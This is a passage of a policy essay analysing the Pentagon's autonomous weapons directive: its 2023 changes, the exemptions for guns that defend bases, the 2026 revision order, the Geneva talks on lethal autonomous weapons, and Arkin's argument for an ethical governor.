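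Some of the directive's requirements are weaker than they look. Scharre notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and now has to give "sufficient confidence" that they do. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This is realistic, since any weapon that ever fires needs some tolerance of error, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

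The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects nobody meant to attack, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Human Rights Watch objects that the definition now covers only force against unintended targets, rather than all the damage an attack causes, but the inclusion of unacceptable collateral damage weakens this objection. A Pentagon official said the aim had been to broaden the definition.

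### Guns that defend a base

Some weapons need no senior review. The exemptions matter most for patrols, because one of them covers guns that defend buildings and camps. Applied to invented systems, the rules work out like this:

| Weapon or robot | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Sentry gun that can fire only at a target its operator has selected | No |
| The same gun with an added mode that selects people, even if an operator can stop it | Yes |
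| Supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack | No |
| Drone that gives people electric shocks automatically | Yes |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones automatically without physical force | No |
| Unarmed robot that summons armed guards | Outside the directive |

The second row matches the Super aEgis II, whose customers reportedly chose the setting that requires a password. The same choice would not exempt an American gun, because the directive covers every mode a weapon is intended to have. Otherwise, a gun could be exempted in one setting and a later commander could switch it to another.

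The exemption for bases covers only materiel (equipment). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre thinks the new wording has the same effect. But equipment often has people in it. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was a materiel target with two crew aboard. A gun allowed to fire automatically at vehicles approaching a gate would raise the same problem if it mistook an ambulance for a car bomb.

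The 2023 text also widened the exemptions. A supervised gun no longer has to be at the base it defends. Scharre explains that the old requirement kept people nearby who could shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, even if the attack is not sudden or overwhelming. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this makes an armed robot dog easier to develop.

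The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, though another clause still requires legal reviews. It is not known how often the senior review or the waiver has been used. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. It also cites an official who declined in 2023 to discuss individual weapons.

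### Lost contact

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This is the rule on lost contact mentioned in the last section, and the 2023 text no longer contains it.

The practical change may be small. A weapon intended to pick its own targets once it loses the link to its operator has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. A weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must still stop or get further input from its operator, and without a link it can only stop. But the designer of a remotely controlled gun no longer has an explicit instruction covering a lost link.

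The omission could matter more for supervised guns. If an enemy jams the link to a gun defending a base at a distance from its operators, nobody can veto its shots or walk over and switch it off. The directive requires a design that lets an operator intervene even when the weapon fails, and it lists jamming as a cause of failure, so on a careful reading, the gun would have to hold its fire. Stating this explicitly would leave less to interpretation.

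### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required annual reviews afterwards. Its stated aims include adopting AI that respects the chain of command, and it holds commanders responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, also expected the new text by early September.

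The 2023 directive appears to have been the latest public version at the start of December 2026, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. Related changes were still under way. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials were then setting deadlines for organising a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

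DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* covers one objection to the timetable. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, asked how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such accidents so that host countries would restrict American bases. An adversary could therefore gain by using ambiguous signals to provoke a false alarm, as well as by escaping detection.

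The existing safeguards also depend on work that the Pentagon has not finished. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) adds that the auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the directive. But without monitoring after deployment,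 nobody will learn a guard system's real false-alarm rate.

### Delay as a risk

Two other Pentagon documents from 2026 favour faster decisions. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News read the document and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is a move from humans approving actions in advance towards humans supervising them with the power to veto. The chapter also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

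The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says autonomy raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is compatible with the chapter, which describes a possible future rather than present practice. But monitoring an AI that has already begun to act is a different job from having to start the action.

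The AI company Anthropic, whose tools the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, fell out with the department over human approval for the use of force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision.

The other document is a memo about drones near military bases, which Hegseth issued in late September and reissued in corrected form on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The memo is also meant to help the department buy and field these systems faster.

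The cost rule for alarms weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of acting wrongly, so it makes sense to record both. A base commander who lets a real attack through because a form was late has made a serious mistake. But if commanders have to report every refusal and nobody keeps an equal record of shots at harmless objects, they will have a reason to approve doubtful requests. Near El Paso, officers fired a laser at an apparent party balloon. A record of refusals would have left them out but included an official who told them to wait for the FAA.

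The memo concerns drones, and shooting down a harmless one usually destroys only property. It would be a much worse model for a gun used against people, because a wrongful shot would kill someone.

### The Geneva mandate

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of them want. Anews reports that in November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker.

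The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text, and noted that 163 states had called a month earlier for an instrument to be negotiated. Both reactions are fair, because states that had only discussed the subject now have a mandate to draft a text but have not promised to make it binding.

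Even a strong protocol might not apply to most patrol systems, because the convention covers armed conflict and excludes internal disturbances such as riots. It could cover a gun on a disputed border during a war, but national law would have to regulate a police drone or an armed guard robot at a factory in peacetime.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition co-founded by Human Rights Watch, makes similar demands. In its strongest form, the argument is that a weapon only needs to identify a missile to shoot one down, but to shoot a person lawfully in war it must tell a fighter from a civilian and detect whether the person is wounded or trying to surrender. Much of this depends on intention, which sensors do not measure,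 whereas a human can look again or ask a question before deciding.

For weapons that guard a place, the rarity of real threats supports the ban on force triggered by an alarm alone, because the ban prevents every shot that a false alarm would otherwise cause. But supporters of the ban have to accept that some defenders might die when an attacker is real and the operator is slow, overwhelmed or cut off. Velez-Green's case for automatic guns against mass attacks in the DMZ is about this situation.

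The ban would not prevent other errors. An operator who approves every request would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to select the target. The reported shooting of a 12-year-old girl by a remotely operated gun in Gaza would not have breached that rule. To address this, Human Rights Watch also demands "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon that remains legal, but the term is no easier to define than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance if a software setting separates a legal gun from an illegal one.

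### Judgement without approval of every shot

US policy is based on the idea that people can exercise judgement before a weapon is switched on. Officials test the weapon, and a commander decides where, when and against what to use it. During a volley of missiles, there may be no time for any further human judgement, and requiring approval for each shot would get sailors killed. A flexible standard can also require more human judgement in a crowded street than on the open sea.

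Ambiguous signals are a weak point of this approach, because a commander who sets conditions in advance can't check whether an object the camera later reports as a rifle is really an umbrella. She could program the gun to request human input whenever the classifier's confidence is low. But the directive requires further input only when the weapon can't complete an attack within its limits, and the gun still wouldn't request input when the classifier is wrong with high confidence. Judgement in advance works best where few harmless things resemble the target, as in an empty stretch of sea, and worst at an entrance that a thousand people use every day.

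The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The directive already makes approval easiest for supervised weapons that target equipment, and refers those that would select people to senior officials. The ICRC would prohibit that second group. The two sides disagree about whether any official should be able to approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, and whether an urgent military need ever justifies skipping the review.

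### A robot that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has defended autonomous weapons research on humanitarian grounds. He argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it has no reason to shoot first and investigate afterwards. He also argues that it feels no fear or anger, and would not distort the evidence to fit an expected attack, as the crew of the USS Vincennes may have done. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. In his view, robots need only behave better than soldiers do in practice. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

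The earlier calculation about delay makes Arkin's first point precise, because the case for waiting depends on how much harm the wait adds if the threat is real. When a guard faces a man with a long dark object, that harm includes the guard's own death. If a robot takes the guard's place, the harm includes the cost of repairing the robot instead, so it can wait through doubts that would justify a frightened guard in firing. This is Arkin's best argument, and it applies precisely when a signal is ambiguous.

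Waiting helps only if nobody else is in danger and the extra time produces better evidence. If the man is pointing the object at a passer-by, the robot has no more time than the guard. A replica rifle may also look just as real after a minute of watching. Arkin's ethical governor addresses unlawful decisions much more than mistaken perceptions. If it receives the label "armed attacker" for an airsoft player, it can enforce every rule correctly and still approve shooting the player.

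Sending a robot in place of a soldier allows more time before a decision to fire, and armies can have this advantage without automatic firing. An officer watching through the robot's camera from another building is also in no danger, so she can wait just as long. She can also recognise a harmless situation that nobody programmed the robot to expect. She may still be angry or biased, so this does not refute Arkin's case. But to show that the software should also decide when to fire, he would need evidence that it makes fewer wrongful decisions than a safe and properly informed operator, and nobody has published such a comparison for patrols.

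An army may also decide that its robots are worth defending. The directive exempts weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, but only if they target equipment and an operator supervises them. Even within these limits, a robot that automatically shoots at an approaching drone to save itself lacks some of the patience that Arkin attributes to it.
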